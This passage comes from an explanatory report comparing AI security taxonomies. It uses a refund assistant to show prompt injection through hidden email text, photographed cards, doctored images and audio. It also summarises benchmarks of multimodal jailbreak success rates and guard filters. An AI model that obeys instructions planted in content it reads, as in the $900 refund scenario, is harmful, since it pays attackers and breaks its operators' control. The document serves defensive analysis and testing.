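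A second model could check the first, but Mend.io warns that a checker from the same model family may miss the same errors. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, if the shop shows the whole email to another copy of the model and asks whether the refund looks right, the white text may fool that copy too. Code that looks up the order in the shop's records doesn't have to read the email.

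### Why one case gets several labels

OWASP's entries don't all describe the same aspect of a failure:

- Prompt Injection is a route into the application.
- Sensitive Information Disclosure is an outcome, whether an attacker caused it or not.
- Excessive Agency is a property of the design. The refund tool has too much power from the day the developers install it, even if nobody ever abuses it.
- Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are flaws in a particular component.

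The other entries are just as mixed. Misinformation is an outcome, Supply Chain is about where a part came from, and Improper Output Handling is a missing check. A single incident can easily belong under several entries.

The CWE entries that *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* matches to the 2025 list show the same mixture. Prompt Injection corresponds to five weaknesses, including one written specifically for it. Sensitive Information Disclosure and System Prompt Leakage both correspond to a single weakness, CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information). Misinformation has no counterpart because it comes from how models generate text rather than from a classic coding mistake.

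It is therefore normal for one case to have several labels. Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labeled, 37 had more than one. The sample documentation from AWS requires exactly one code per risk, so an analyst would have to choose between the route, the outcome and the design. Two analysts who understood a case the same way could then record different codes.

Extra labels make the counts harder to use. If 100 cases have 140 labels between them, the category percentages add up to 140%. A rise in one category may also only mean that analysts have become more thorough.

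### How the email turns into a payment

In this version of the $900 refund example, the assistant can pay refunds without a clerk's approval. The model sends the refund tool two values, called arguments: the amount and the account to pay.

| Step | Component | What happens | OWASP label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input channel | A customer's email brings in an instruction in white text. | Prompt Injection |
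| 2 | Application code | The application puts the email, the system prompt and the refund policy into one context window. | None, as this is normal operation |
| 3 | Model | The model follows the white text and writes a request for $900 to the attacker's account. | Prompt Injection |
| 4 | Code between the model and the tool | The application passes on both arguments without comparing them with the order. | Improper Output Handling |
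| 5 | Refund tool | The tool accepts any amount and any account, and needs no approval. | Excessive Agency |
| 6 | The shop's bank account | The shop loses $900. | None |

The last row has no label because none of the ten entries is about stolen money. Unbounded Consumption covers the cost of running the model, not payments the model makes. Someone who knew only that $900 was missing would have trouble choosing an entry.

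Steps 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart in practice. If the kettle cost $40, code that compares the request with the order would reject the $900 refund, which fixes the improper output handling. The developers could also limit the tool to refunding the card used for the purchase. An attacker then couldn't supply an account number, which fixes that part of the excessive agency. A programmer might make both changes together in the same file.

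Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* describes the core problem as actions whose scope is too broad and poorly controlled. On that reading, Excessive Agency also includes step 4, because a missing check is poor control. The guide also describes how attackers can use prompt injection to exploit the extra power, which connects steps 3 and 5.

Choosing a label matters less than choosing which step to fix. An email filter at step 1 may catch white text but miss an instruction in pale gray. A check at step 4 doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instruction.

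A check against the order still won't stop every bad payment. Suppose there is no attacker, but the model invents the 90-day return period and refunds a kettle bought 80 days ago. Both of the changes above would allow the refund, because the amount matches the order and the money goes back to the customer's own card. This case starts with Misinformation instead of Prompt Injection, and to prevent it the shop needs code that compares the purchase date with the real return period.

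### A component or an actor?

OWASP published its companion list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on December 9, 2025, although the title is dated 2026. According to CyberSaint, the list had more than 100 contributors and a review board from NIST, Cisco, Microsoft and AWS. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

Invicti reports that the 2026 LLM list is the first edition to distinguish between a model as a component and a model as an actor. An actor uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and has consequences further downstream.

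This definition leaves it unclear whether a model needs all three features or only one of them. Mend.io turns them into questions to ask about any AI component:

- Can it call tools or other systems?
- Does it keep information between sessions?
- What can it write to, and what depends on that?

The refund assistant meets two of the three criteria for an actor. It can call a tool and write to the payment system, where its mistakes cost money, but it keeps no information between sessions.

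A10 Networks, a security vendor, proposes a simpler test based on authority. A model on its own only produces suggestions, while an agent runs with credentials and permissions that an attacker can inherit. The assistant that pays refunds by itself has such authority. TrustThink's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025) describes the agentic list as covering semi-autonomous systems, so the list would also apply to an assistant that asks a clerk about large payments.

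Putting these tests together gives a workable answer for different versions of the assistant:

| Version of the assistant | Lists to use |
|---|---|
| Searches documents and drafts replies, and a clerk handles all refunds | LLM list |
| Pays small refunds itself and asks a clerk about large ones | Both |
| Pays all refunds itself | Both |
| Also keeps notes on customers between sessions | Both, with extra attention to memory |

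The top row is debatable, since document search is also a tool of sorts. But the version in that row can't change anything outside the conversation, and a clerk sees everything it writes before a customer does.

Mend.io writes that teams are meant to move to the agentic list once a model counts as an actor, while Cyber Security News reports that they should use the two lists together. Using both makes more sense, because an assistant that can pay refunds still has all the risks it had before.

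A team that uses both lists shouldn't add the findings from each together, however. In ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker redirects an agent's objective through content the agent reads. The white text in the email does this, and it also counts as Prompt Injection under the LLM list. A tester who records that email under both headings has found only one problem.

Memory doesn't separate the lists cleanly either. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry on Prompt Injection now covers instructions that persist in memory, even though memory is supposed to be a mark of an actor. Suppose the shop lets the assistant save a summary of each email among the company documents, and the white text ends up in one of the summaries. The assistant may then find it weeks later while answering a different customer. To prevent this, the shop would have to delete the summary as well as the original email.

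## How well are images, audio and video covered as inputs?

An attacker who can't get an instruction past the refund assistant's email filter may send it in a photograph or voice message instead. OWASP and MITRE classify such attacks as prompt injection, and Cisco's framework has separate entries for images, audio and video. There are far fewer tests and defenses designed for these media than risk categories that cover them.

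### How a picture or a recording can steer a model

A model that accepts images needs an encoder to turn each one into numbers it can process alongside words. Schneider explains in *Multimodal prompt injection* that these numbers join the text tokens (the small units into which a model divides text), and that many audio models turn speech into an acoustic representation instead of written words. Images and audio therefore enter the same undivided stream as the developer's instructions.

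The simplest method is to put readable text in a picture, as in the photograph of the kettle beside a card with the $900 instruction. The chip maker NVIDIA gives the harmless example of a T-shirt printed with a line of code, which a model may read and treat as an instruction. The shop's input channel is at fault because it checks the email's text but passes on the attachment unchecked. The shop could run text recognition on each picture and filter the result, which should catch a clearly written card.

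Text recognition doesn't help if the attacker changes a picture in ways people don't notice. Schneier (2023), in *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a study that tested such attacks on both images and sounds. The researchers computed a slight disturbance corresponding to an instruction and blended it into a picture or recording. When a user asked an unmodified model about the file, the disturbance steered the answer or made the model follow the instruction for the rest of the conversation. The weak component is the model, including its encoder. A person notices nothing unusual in the file, and a text filter has no words to check. Eugene Bagdasaryan of Cornell, the lead author, told Dark Reading that the user "has no idea" the file contains anything bad (*LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio*).

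A voice message can also contain a spoken instruction. Some applications transcribe a recording before the model receives it. This may be slower, but the instruction should then appear in the transcript, where the email filter can check it. NVIDIA describes newer models that take in sound and pictures without first converting them to text. With these models, the filter has no transcript to check.

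An attacker can lay text over a few frames of a video. If a fault in the frame-selection code causes the application to check one set of frames but send the model another, the application may approve a clip whose overlay the model then reads. A text filter wouldn't catch the overlay because it is part of the picture.

An attacker can also split a request between media. For example, an email might ask the assistant to "use the details in the photo", while the photo shows only the amount $900 and a stranger's account number. Neither part alone is an order to pay the stranger, so a filter that checks them separately may approve both, even if it can read the text in the photo. The fault lies in the application code, which combines the parts without checking what they mean together.

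### Success rates for attacks with images

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of attacks that combine pictures and text. They collected 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories and used five published attack methods to produce 47,524 picture-prompt pairs. They then tested 1,100 attacks per method, 20 from each subcategory, on 15 models. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

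The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the six closed models. BAP uses a single message, while IDEATOR uses a multi-turn conversation. The other three put the harmful request in the image as text, and FC Attack arranges that text as a flowchart.

| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 76 | 61 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 38 | 85 | 71 | 83 |
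| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 9 | 56 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 33 | 3 | 63 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 67 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 53 | 43 | 37 | 66 |
| Average of the six | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 | 77 |

Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that attacks with text in the image are consistently more successful. One such attack, CSDJ, beat both BAP and IDEATOR on every model in the table, but another, MML, succeeded only 3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 44 percent for BAP.

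The three versions of Claude Opus also show why a test needs more than one attack method. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56 to 3 percent, but BAP's rose from 8 to 44 percent. A team that tested only with MML would have concluded that the update had nearly solved the problem.

Some models seem to have faced a different set of MML attacks from others, though. The sampling plan gives the first content category 80 attacks, but the success rate against Opus 4.6 in that category is 71.95 percent, which isn't a whole number of attacks out of 80. Different attacks are unlikely to account for a fall of 53 percentage points, but they make smaller differences in the MML column less reliable.

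Averages can also hide large differences between content categories. MML succeeded against Gemini less than 5 percent of the time in four of the ten categories, including privacy and physical harm, and more than 90 percent of the time in two others. A filter that covers only some subjects could produce this pattern.

With 1,100 attacks per method, chance alone can move a success rate by about three percentage points either way. The judge is probably a bigger source of error. Gallivanone and colleagues warn that it can misjudge replies that mix harmful material with cautious discussion, and they advise readers to treat the results as relative. They also counted empty replies as failed attacks. These replies probably came from the providers' filters, and the Claude models returned more of them than the other models did.

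Most important for the refund assistant, these attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user wants the forbidden material. In the kettle photograph, a stranger is attacking the shop, and the instruction asks for a refund, something the assistant is supposed to provide. Training a model to refuse requests for malware may do nothing to stop that instruction. The photographed card could therefore work more or less often than the 77 percent reported for CSDJ. The table also compares image attacks only with one another, so it doesn't show how much a picture adds over a plain-text request.

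An attacker may not need access to the shop's model to prepare an attack. Gallivanone and colleagues created their attacks on open models that they ran themselves, and many of the attacks also worked on the closed models.

These percentages don't apply to voice messages or video, because every attack in the dataset uses a still image. Gallivanone and colleagues mention an older benchmark, SafeBench, that includes audio. The Cornell study demonstrated in 2023 that sound can carry an injection. However, it consisted of a few proof-of-concept examples on two models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed against a current voice assistant.

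### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers, not criminals, carried out all the attacks described so far. Park's Trend Micro article, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, lists images among the outside sources that can covertly manipulate AI agents, but this too is security research. Invicti describes injection through media as "increasingly viable" without naming a victim. The Cornell attack counts as "feasible" under MITRE's maturity levels because it worked in a research setting.

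Criminals have fooled systems that read images, as in MITRE's tax authority example. But that system compared faces and didn't follow instructions, so the case isn't evidence of prompt injection.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a subtly altered photograph would look like a normal picture of a kettle in the shop's logs.

### Mention, definition, test and control

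Two people can disagree about whether a scheme "covers" images because they expect different things from it. There are at least four levels of coverage:

- A mention names the medium somewhere in the text, perhaps in an example.
- A definition makes clear which attacks belong in the category, so that two people would classify the same photograph in the same way.
- A test is a procedure or set of cases for finding out whether an application is vulnerable.
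- A control is a measure that prevents the attack or limits the damage.

A scheme can reach one level without reaching the next. For example, a developer can learn about the risk from the photographed card by reading a sentence about hidden text in images, but that sentence doesn't show whether the shop's assistant would follow the instructions on the card.

The next table applies these levels to five schemes. Its row for OWASP's 2026 edition relies on Invicti and Respan, and its NIST row relies on Kiribuchi et al. and Chang et al.

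| Scheme | Mention | Definition | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2025 | Images | A general one that applies to any content the model reads | One example scenario and general advice to simulate attacks | Seven general controls, none for a particular medium |
| OWASP 2026 | Images, audio and video | Prompt Injection explicitly includes cross-modal attacks | None reported for a particular medium | None reported for a particular medium |
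| MITRE ATLAS | "Multimedia" | Indirect injection includes multimedia | Chatbot scenarios in development, with no medium specified | A list of mitigations that is not arranged by medium |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No medium in the entry names | General entries for evasion and prompt injection | Little emphasis on practical use | Mitigations in outline |
| Cisco | Images, audio, video and sensors | Nine named subtechniques | Proposed as a basis for test cases | Incomplete in the first release |

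OWASP's 2025 definition of prompt injection is broader than its examples. It includes inputs that people can't see, "as long as the content is parsed by the model", so it covers both the photographed card and the invisible changes to a picture. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also discusses instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text. OWASP acknowledges that current techniques may have trouble detecting cross-modal attacks and calls for research into defenses made for multimodal systems.

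OWASP already used the term "cross-modal attacks" in 2025 and included an attack scenario with an image, although Respan writes that the 2026 entry "added" them. The change seems to be in emphasis and detail, since Invicti describes an expanded scope that covers audio and video as well as images. It matters more to someone defending a telephone assistant than to someone defending a mailbox that receives photographs.

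MITRE ATLAS mentions multimedia in a sub-technique, *Indirect*, which covers prompts that arrive through a separate data channel, such as "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites". The parent technique, *LLM Prompt Injection*, defines malicious prompts by their effect on the model. Its sub-techniques, Direct, Indirect and Triggered (added in October 2025), are named for how an instruction reaches the model or takes effect. An analyst who files the kettle photograph under Indirect therefore has to record separately that it was a photograph.

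ATLAS may gain tests. MITRE (2026) describes scripts for simulating attacks on AI systems, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots. Testers can choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to publish the scripts and connect them to Caldera, its tool for simulating intrusions. A text-only scenario would be useful for the email filter but wouldn't test the handling of photographs.

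The crosswalk by Kiribuchi and colleagues matches their attacks to 22 NIST identifiers, none of which is named after a medium. The kettle photograph would fall under Indirect Prompt Injection, and a picture that makes a classifier mistake a kettle for a toaster would fall under Evasion.

### Cisco's nine entries for media

Chang and colleagues' scheme goes further than the others in naming types of attack. It has one technique for multimodal injection, with four subtechniques, and a separate objective for cross-modal risks, with four more. A subtechnique for sensor spoofing brings the total to nine of 112, or 8 percent. Excluding the 25 content categories, which are not methods of attack, the share is nine of 87, or about 10 percent.

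The appendix to their report names these entries but doesn't define them, so this table shows the entry whose name most closely matches each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Closest Cisco subtechnique |
|---|---|
| An instruction on a photographed card | Image-Text Injection |
| Unnoticeable changes to a photograph | Image Manipulation |
| A spoken instruction in a voice message | Audio Command Injection |
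| Unnoticeable changes to a recording | Audio Command Injection, though the attack need not contain an audible command |
| Text laid over a video | Video Overlay Manipulation |
| A request divided between an email and a photo | Convergence Payload Injection or Image-Text Injection |

The match in the last row is uncertain, and the choice affects the statistics. Image-Text Injection falls under the objective Goal Hijacking, while Convergence Payload Injection falls under Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks. Two analysts could therefore interpret the email and photo the same way but count them under different objectives.

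The other four names are Contradictory Inputs Attack, Modality Skewing, Chained Payload Execution and Sensor Spoofing. It is unclear which name fits the doctored photograph of a cracked kettle, which contains no instruction. It might be Image Manipulation because somebody altered the image, or Sensor Spoofing because the assistant uses it as evidence about the physical world. It might even be a Contradictory Inputs Attack if the order history shows that the customer returned the kettle last month.

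Still, the nine names are useful as a checklist. A tester who works through them will at least ask about voice messages and video, which she might not do after reading the 2025 OWASP entry.

### Does Cisco's comparison table hold up?

In a table, Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others on seven dimensions. On the "Multi-modal" dimension, they score ATLAS and OWASP "No", NIST "Partial" and their own framework "Yes". Their report appeared in December 2025, so the relevant OWASP edition is the 2025 one.

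Chang and colleagues' "No" for OWASP on multimodality is wrong if a mention counts as coverage. The 2025 entry has a paragraph on multimodal AI and an attack scenario in which an image carries the malicious prompt. Kiribuchi and colleagues listed multimodal interactions among the emerging concerns that OWASP addresses, though they also thought its focus on LLMs might limit its use for other modalities. In the appendix explaining their scores, Chang and colleagues criticize OWASP's short list, limited treatment of content and lack of detail, but give no reason for the multimodality score.

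The "No" for ATLAS is even harder to defend. Chang and colleagues define multimodality broadly, as threats across data types that include images, audio, video and sensor streams, and give attacks on image classifiers as an example. According to CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, the examples in ATLAS also include small disturbances that mislead image classifiers, and its documented cases involve biometric recognition and the classifiers in autonomous vehicles. The indirect injection entry adds multimedia for LLMs. In their own appendix, Chang and colleagues write of "gaps" in ATLAS's coverage of multimodal attacks, which sounds more like "Partial" than "No".

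A stricter standard, requiring a separate category for each medium or for combinations of media, could justify the scores for OWASP and ATLAS, since neither has such categories. But NIST's entry names don't refer to media either, so it is hard to see why it gets "Partial" under that standard. If applied consistently, the loose standard gives all three schemes at least "Partial", and the strict one seems to give all three "No".

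Cisco's "Yes" is fair for named categories but too generous for controls. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release doesn't comprehensively match objectives to controls, and they describe standard test suites as a future goal. They also gave their own framework "Yes" on all seven dimensions, several of which match the principles they designed it around. Buyers comparing products should treat the table as a description of Cisco's priorities, not an independent assessment.

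### Which controls still work on a photograph?

Some of OWASP's seven controls for prompt injection are less useful than others when the instruction is in a picture. OWASP recommends semantic filters and string-checking, which search for suspicious meanings or sequences of characters. These can check the photographed card only after text recognition has extracted its words, and they can't detect invisible changes to a picture because those changes contain no text.

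The advice to separate and label untrusted content only partly helps. The application can label the whole photograph as coming from a customer, but it can't easily separate the kettle, which the assistant needs to look at, from the card beside it. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore attempts to change its instructions works only if the model recognizes the card as one.

OWASP also recommends minimal permissions, human approval for risky actions and ordinary code that checks the output's format. These controls act after the model has produced its output, so they work as well against attacks in images or audio as against attacks in hidden white text.

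Regular attack simulations, the last of the seven, help with photographs only if the testers send some. The shop could repeat its 100-email test with the same refund instruction written on photographed cards, and then spoken in voice messages. It should report the results for each medium separately, because a filter that stops 99 of 100 written instructions may stop none of the spoken ones.

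## How well are generated images, audio and video covered?

A photographed card or a spoken instruction can cost the shop money, but a generated picture may harm someone who has never heard of the shop. Lists of application risks mostly omit harm to such people. Taxonomies of harmful content cover it better, although they have gaps around likeness, consent and impersonation.

### Whom does a taxonomy protect?

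OWASP describes its 2026 list as a guide to the most critical security risks "facing applications powered by large language models". Suppose the shop adds a tool that makes short narrated videos about how to descale a kettle. A user uploads a photograph of one of the shop's cashiers and gets a sexual video of her. This harms the cashier, who may never have used the tool. The application itself has not faced any risk in the usual sense, because it stays online, leaks nothing and gives its user what he asked for.

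| Who is harmed | Example | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The shop pays a fraudulent $900 refund | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency |
| A user | A clerk relies on an invented return period | Misinformation |
| Someone whose data the application holds | A customer's address leaks | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Someone the output depicts | The cashier appears in a sexual video | None |
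| Someone the output deceives | A grandmother sends money to a cloned voice | None that clearly fits |
| Someone whose work the output copies | The video stars a cartoon character that belongs to a studio | None |

The list does protect some people who may never have used the application, such as a shop customer whose address leaks. But it protects her because the application holds her data. That reason doesn't apply to the cashier, whose photograph came from the user.

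OWASP's main advice doesn't help the cashier much either. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, tell developers to build the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". But a video tool that has no rule against the request will make the video without being fooled, and without anything in the application breaking.

This is a large gap, since about half of the incidents the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 belong to groups whose incidents mostly involve synthetic media.

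### The $25 million video call

The $25 million video call in Marchal et al.'s collection shows how OWASP's ten entries apply to such a case. Suppose the scammers used an online service to make the fake colleagues from pictures and recordings they had found themselves, and the service's operator looks for the case in OWASP's list.

| Entry (2026) | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Only if the service forbids such likenesses | The scammers might disguise their request to get around the rule. |
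| Sensitive Information Disclosure | No | The scammers brought the pictures and recordings with them. |
| Excessive Agency | No | The service only made a video, and a person moved the money. |
| Supply Chain | No | Every outside component was what it claimed to be. |
| Data and Model Poisoning | No | Nobody tampered with the model or its data. |
| Unbounded Consumption | No | A fake colleague needs no more computing than an honest presenter. |
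| Misinformation | Partly | The output was false and convincing, but the service's user knew that. |
| Hidden Context Exposure | No | The scammers had no need for the service's private instructions. |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | No | The service didn't search a document store. |
| Improper Output Handling | No | The file was an ordinary video and did no damage to the software that played it. |

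According to DCOD, an attack in OWASP's model ends in leaked data, excessive consumption or misinformation. Only misinformation resembles what happened on the call. Help Net Security reports that the project leads' explanation of this entry includes "misleading output" that sounds believable to humans and can lead to financial loss. Read literally, that description fits the fake colleagues rather well.

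But the leads' examples involve people and programs that rely on an application and get a bad answer from it, such as when a model's output authorizes an action. The remedies address that kind of error. A developer can check an answer about kettles against the written policy, but a similar check would not have stopped the scammers, who wanted a false video. An operator could file the fraud under Misinformation and still not have a useful control.

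The entries fit much better when the same technique is used against an LLM application. Suppose a scammer phones the shop's telephone assistant, imitates the owner's voice and asks for a $900 refund. The operator is the victim, and the case belongs under Excessive Agency because the refund tool has too much power. The cloned voice could be identical in both frauds, but OWASP's list covers the one in which the operator loses money through an LLM application.

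### Schemes that sort harmful outputs

Taxonomies of harmful outputs are older than the current OWASP list. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) reviews the literature on programs such as DALL-E and Midjourney. It identifies 22 types of risk, from biased training data to malicious use, and sorts them by the groups of people they affect. The typology is more explicit than most later ones about whom it protects, but it covers only still images.

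NIST's 2024 *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), which is separate from its taxonomy of attacks, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several of these risks concern people who don't use the application. One, Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content, explicitly includes synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, also has 12 categories, called hazards, which it designed for testing what chatbots write. Its multimodal tests add pictures to the questions but still evaluate written answers, so they cover systems that take images as input rather than systems that generate images, audio or video.

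The 25 content categories in Cisco's framework are meant for text, images, audio and video. Chang and colleagues write that the categories "remain consistent across modalities", while detection and enforcement vary by medium. For example, a hateful slogan is hate speech whether it appears in a message or on a banner in a picture, but a text filter will catch it only in the message.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with separate taxonomies for images and text, which have seven and nine categories. Six categories appear in both. The image taxonomy adds Legal Rights, which covers intellectual property and the right of publicity, and the text taxonomy adds Cybersecurity, Privacy, and Economic Harm and Scams.

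| Topic | NIST AI 600-1 | MLCommons | Cisco's content categories | UniSAFE's image taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness and consent | Discussed under Intellectual Property; intimate images under abusive content | No separate category; Privacy and Defamation cover parts | No separate category | Right of Publicity, mainly for advertising and false associations |
| Sexual imagery | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual Content; Sex-Related Crimes | Sexual Content and Exploitation | Explicit Nudity; Sexual Violence |
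| Child abuse material | Named under abusive content | Child Sexual Exploitation | Child Abuse / Exploitation | No separate subcategory |
| Impersonation | Closest to Information Integrity | Closest to Non-Violent Crimes, which include fraud | Closest to Scams and Deception | Event Manipulation, for public figures in invented situations |
| Copyright | Intellectual Property | Intellectual Property | Intellectual Property Compromise | Intellectual Property |
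| Provenance | A main theme of the recommended actions, but not one of the 12 risks | None | None | None, though some rules allow clearly labeled fakes |

All four schemes cover sexual imagery and copyright, but they spread misuse of a person's likeness across different categories. UniSAFE comes closest to giving it a category of its own. Its Right of Publicity rule forbids using a person's name, image or likeness to sell or endorse goods without consent, as well as false associations between people and products. A fake advertisement in which the cashier recommends a kettle breaks that rule. A sexual video of her would instead fall under Explicit Nudity, which applies whether or not she consented. If the video contained no nudity, it might not break either rule. UniSAFE's Sexual Violence rule covers scenes that depict non-consensual acts, rather than scenes made without the consent of the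 person shown.

The split between text and images also creates odd gaps. UniSAFE lists scams and privacy only for text, although the $25 million fraud depended on video and a picture can show a stranger's front door and house number. Cisco avoids this problem by using a single set of categories for every medium, but none of them covers the cashier's likeness.

Most content categories reasonably leave out provenance, a record of where a file came from and who changed it, because it is information about a file rather than a kind of harmful material. A truthful label doesn't make a sexual deepfake harmless. Provenance could help a journalist who receives a suspicious clip, but a finance worker has little time to look for a label during a call. Chang and colleagues recommend provenance tracking, but only for the origin of models and software in the supply chain.

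### When every input is harmless

A filter often has to accept or reject a request from its inputs alone, before the generator starts. For example, a photograph of a crowd outside a church and a recording of gunfire could each belong in a news report, but a generator could combine them to depict a massacre that never happened.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request on four generators that make video with sound. Its 11,024 attacks each combine at least two of text, image, audio and video, and together they cover all 11 possible combinations. Experts checked every input by itself and then the whole request. In 1,450 attacks no input was harmful alone, in 7,224 some were, and in 2,350 all were.

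Three experts then rated each of the 32,592 generated videos. An attack counted as successful only if the video showed the intended harmful scene, not merely the right subject. This table gives the success rates, in percent, for attacks in which each input was harmless on its own. The last row gives the rate for all attacks.

| Inputs per attack | Attacks | LTX-2 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman |
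|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 | 85.7 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Three | 200 | 77.5 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Four | 50 | 60.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | Not tested |
| All attacks, harmful inputs included | 11,024 | 91.7 | 34.0 | 73.2 | 78.8 |

Harmless inputs can add up to a harmful video, but they aren't an especially reliable way to get one. Pooling the first three rows gives about 84 percent for LTX-2 and 29 percent for Seedance, both below the rates for all attacks. MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman were tested on only some of the attacks, so small differences between the columns mean little.

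Of the four models, Jiang and colleagues tested only Seedance as a closed commercial service with its own safeguards switched on. It produced no video for 3,804 requests, which they counted as refusals. Of the 7,220 videos it produced, 52 percent were harmful.

The success rate of attacks on Seedance that used harmless inputs rose from 24 percent with two inputs to 74 percent with four. The 74 percent figure comes from only 50 attacks and could easily be off by 12 points, but the rise from two inputs to three is too large to be luck. For LTX-2, the rate fell. A safety test that used only pairs of inputs would therefore have made Seedance look safer, and LTX-2 less safe, than a test with four.

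The success rate also depended on which media were combined. Seedance made the intended harmful video in 36 to 66 percent of attacks that included text, depending on what accompanied the text, and in 6 to 21 percent of attacks that didn't. It may be less able to infer what to make without written instructions. But LTX-2 made the intended video in 99 percent of attacks that used only an image and a recording.

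Since all the attacks combine inputs, they don't show what a generator would have made from one input alone. Lee and colleagues get closer to isolating the effect of combination. They started from 781 harmful pictures that somebody might want and wrote four requests for each. One asks in text, one edits an existing picture, one merges two pictures, and one makes a picture and then changes it in three further steps. The intended result stays the same, so differences in the success rate should come mostly from the form of the request. These are the rates, in percent, for three of the 15 models:

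| Model | Text alone | Edit one picture | Merge two pictures | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that merging pictures and editing them step by step are markedly riskier than ordinary requests in commercial models. That holds for GPT-5, but merging two pictures made almost no difference for Gemini. OmniGen2, an open model, produced far fewer harmful pictures when the request was complicated. It may just be bad at complicated requests, in which case a more capable successor could be more dangerous. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the exact rates are of limited use today.

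The paper's other main finding is that image outputs are less safe than text outputs, but the evidence for it is a weaker comparison. GPT-5 failed in about 30 percent of image tasks and 8 percent of text tasks on average, but the text tasks come from a different set of 1,226 targets under a different taxonomy. Some of the gap may exist because the image requests were harder to recognize as harmful.

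### Can a filter catch the combination?

Jiang and colleagues also tested eight guards, which are models that classify requests as harmful or harmless, on all 11,024 attacks. Six of the guards can process only some of the four media, and they detected between 10 and 60 percent of the attacks. The other two can process all four media. Qwen3-Omni detected 61 percent of the attacks, and GuardReasoner-Omni detected 72 percent.

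A guard that reads every medium can still miss harmful material when harmless material accompanies it. One experiment kept the same harmful input and gradually added harmless ones. The share of harmful cases that Qwen3-Omni caught fell from 79 to 60 percent, and GuardReasoner-Omni's share fell from 73 to 56 percent. An attacker could exploit this by attaching a few harmless pictures.

The team trained its own guard, PerceptGuard, to compare the risk of a whole request with the risk of each part. If every part is safe but the combination isn't, training pushes the risk score for the whole request above the scores for the parts. If one part is harmful, training stops harmless additions from lowering the whole request's score by much. PerceptGuard caught 86 percent of the attacks.

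That result probably overstates PerceptGuard's performance somewhat. Jiang and colleagues kept the test scenarios out of the training data, but they used several of the same attack methods to build both. A new attack method might get past PerceptGuard more often.

PerceptGuard also wrongly flagged 8.55 percent of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24 percent for GuardReasoner-Omni. At these rates, if a video service received 100,000 requests and 100 were harmful, PerceptGuard would catch 86 of the harmful requests and block about 8,500 harmless ones. The 550 test requests may have been trickier than everyday ones, but a service with many honest customers would still need a second check.

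Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, built a filter that changes a request instead of refusing it. It works on generators that turn text and a picture into video:

1. A detector compares the text and picture together with a list of 200 unsafe concepts, such as a shooting.
2. If the highest score passes a threshold, the filter takes the 15 closest concepts and removes their direction from the numbers that represent the risky words.
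3. An image editor changes the picture to remove the closest concept.

In a trial with 100 unsafe prompts, editing both the picture and the text reduced the share of harmful videos from 90 to 10 percent. Editing only the picture left it at 62 percent, and an older text-only method left it at 80 percent, so both parts of the request evidently need attention.

To test the detector on unfamiliar material, Ma and colleagues took 695 prompts from an existing benchmark and paired each with pictures in three ways, so that the text, the picture or both were unsafe. Across the resulting 2,085 cases, the detector was right 96 percent of the time. When only the picture was unsafe, a text-only baseline was right 50 percent of the time.

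None of the 2,085 cases combines safe text with a safe picture to make something harmful. Ma and colleagues present ConceptGuard as a defense against risks from the interaction of text and pictures, but these results only show that it can find a harmful input next to a harmless one. They don't show whether it can detect harm that arises only from the combination, as with the crowd and the gunfire.

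The measured rate of harmful videos also depends on who judges them. Ma and colleagues used an AI model as the judge. Jiang and colleagues tried three AI judges before turning to experts. By majority vote, the AI judges called 49 percent of the videos harmful, while the experts called 76 percent harmful. The AI judges missed harm that sound and picture conveyed together, as well as text and symbols within the frames. ConceptGuard's 10 percent could therefore be too low, but a large improvement remains likely because the same judge scored the unprotected generator. AI judges did much better in UniSAFE, where their ratings of still pictures and text closely followed those of human raters.

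### Harm that isn't visible in the file

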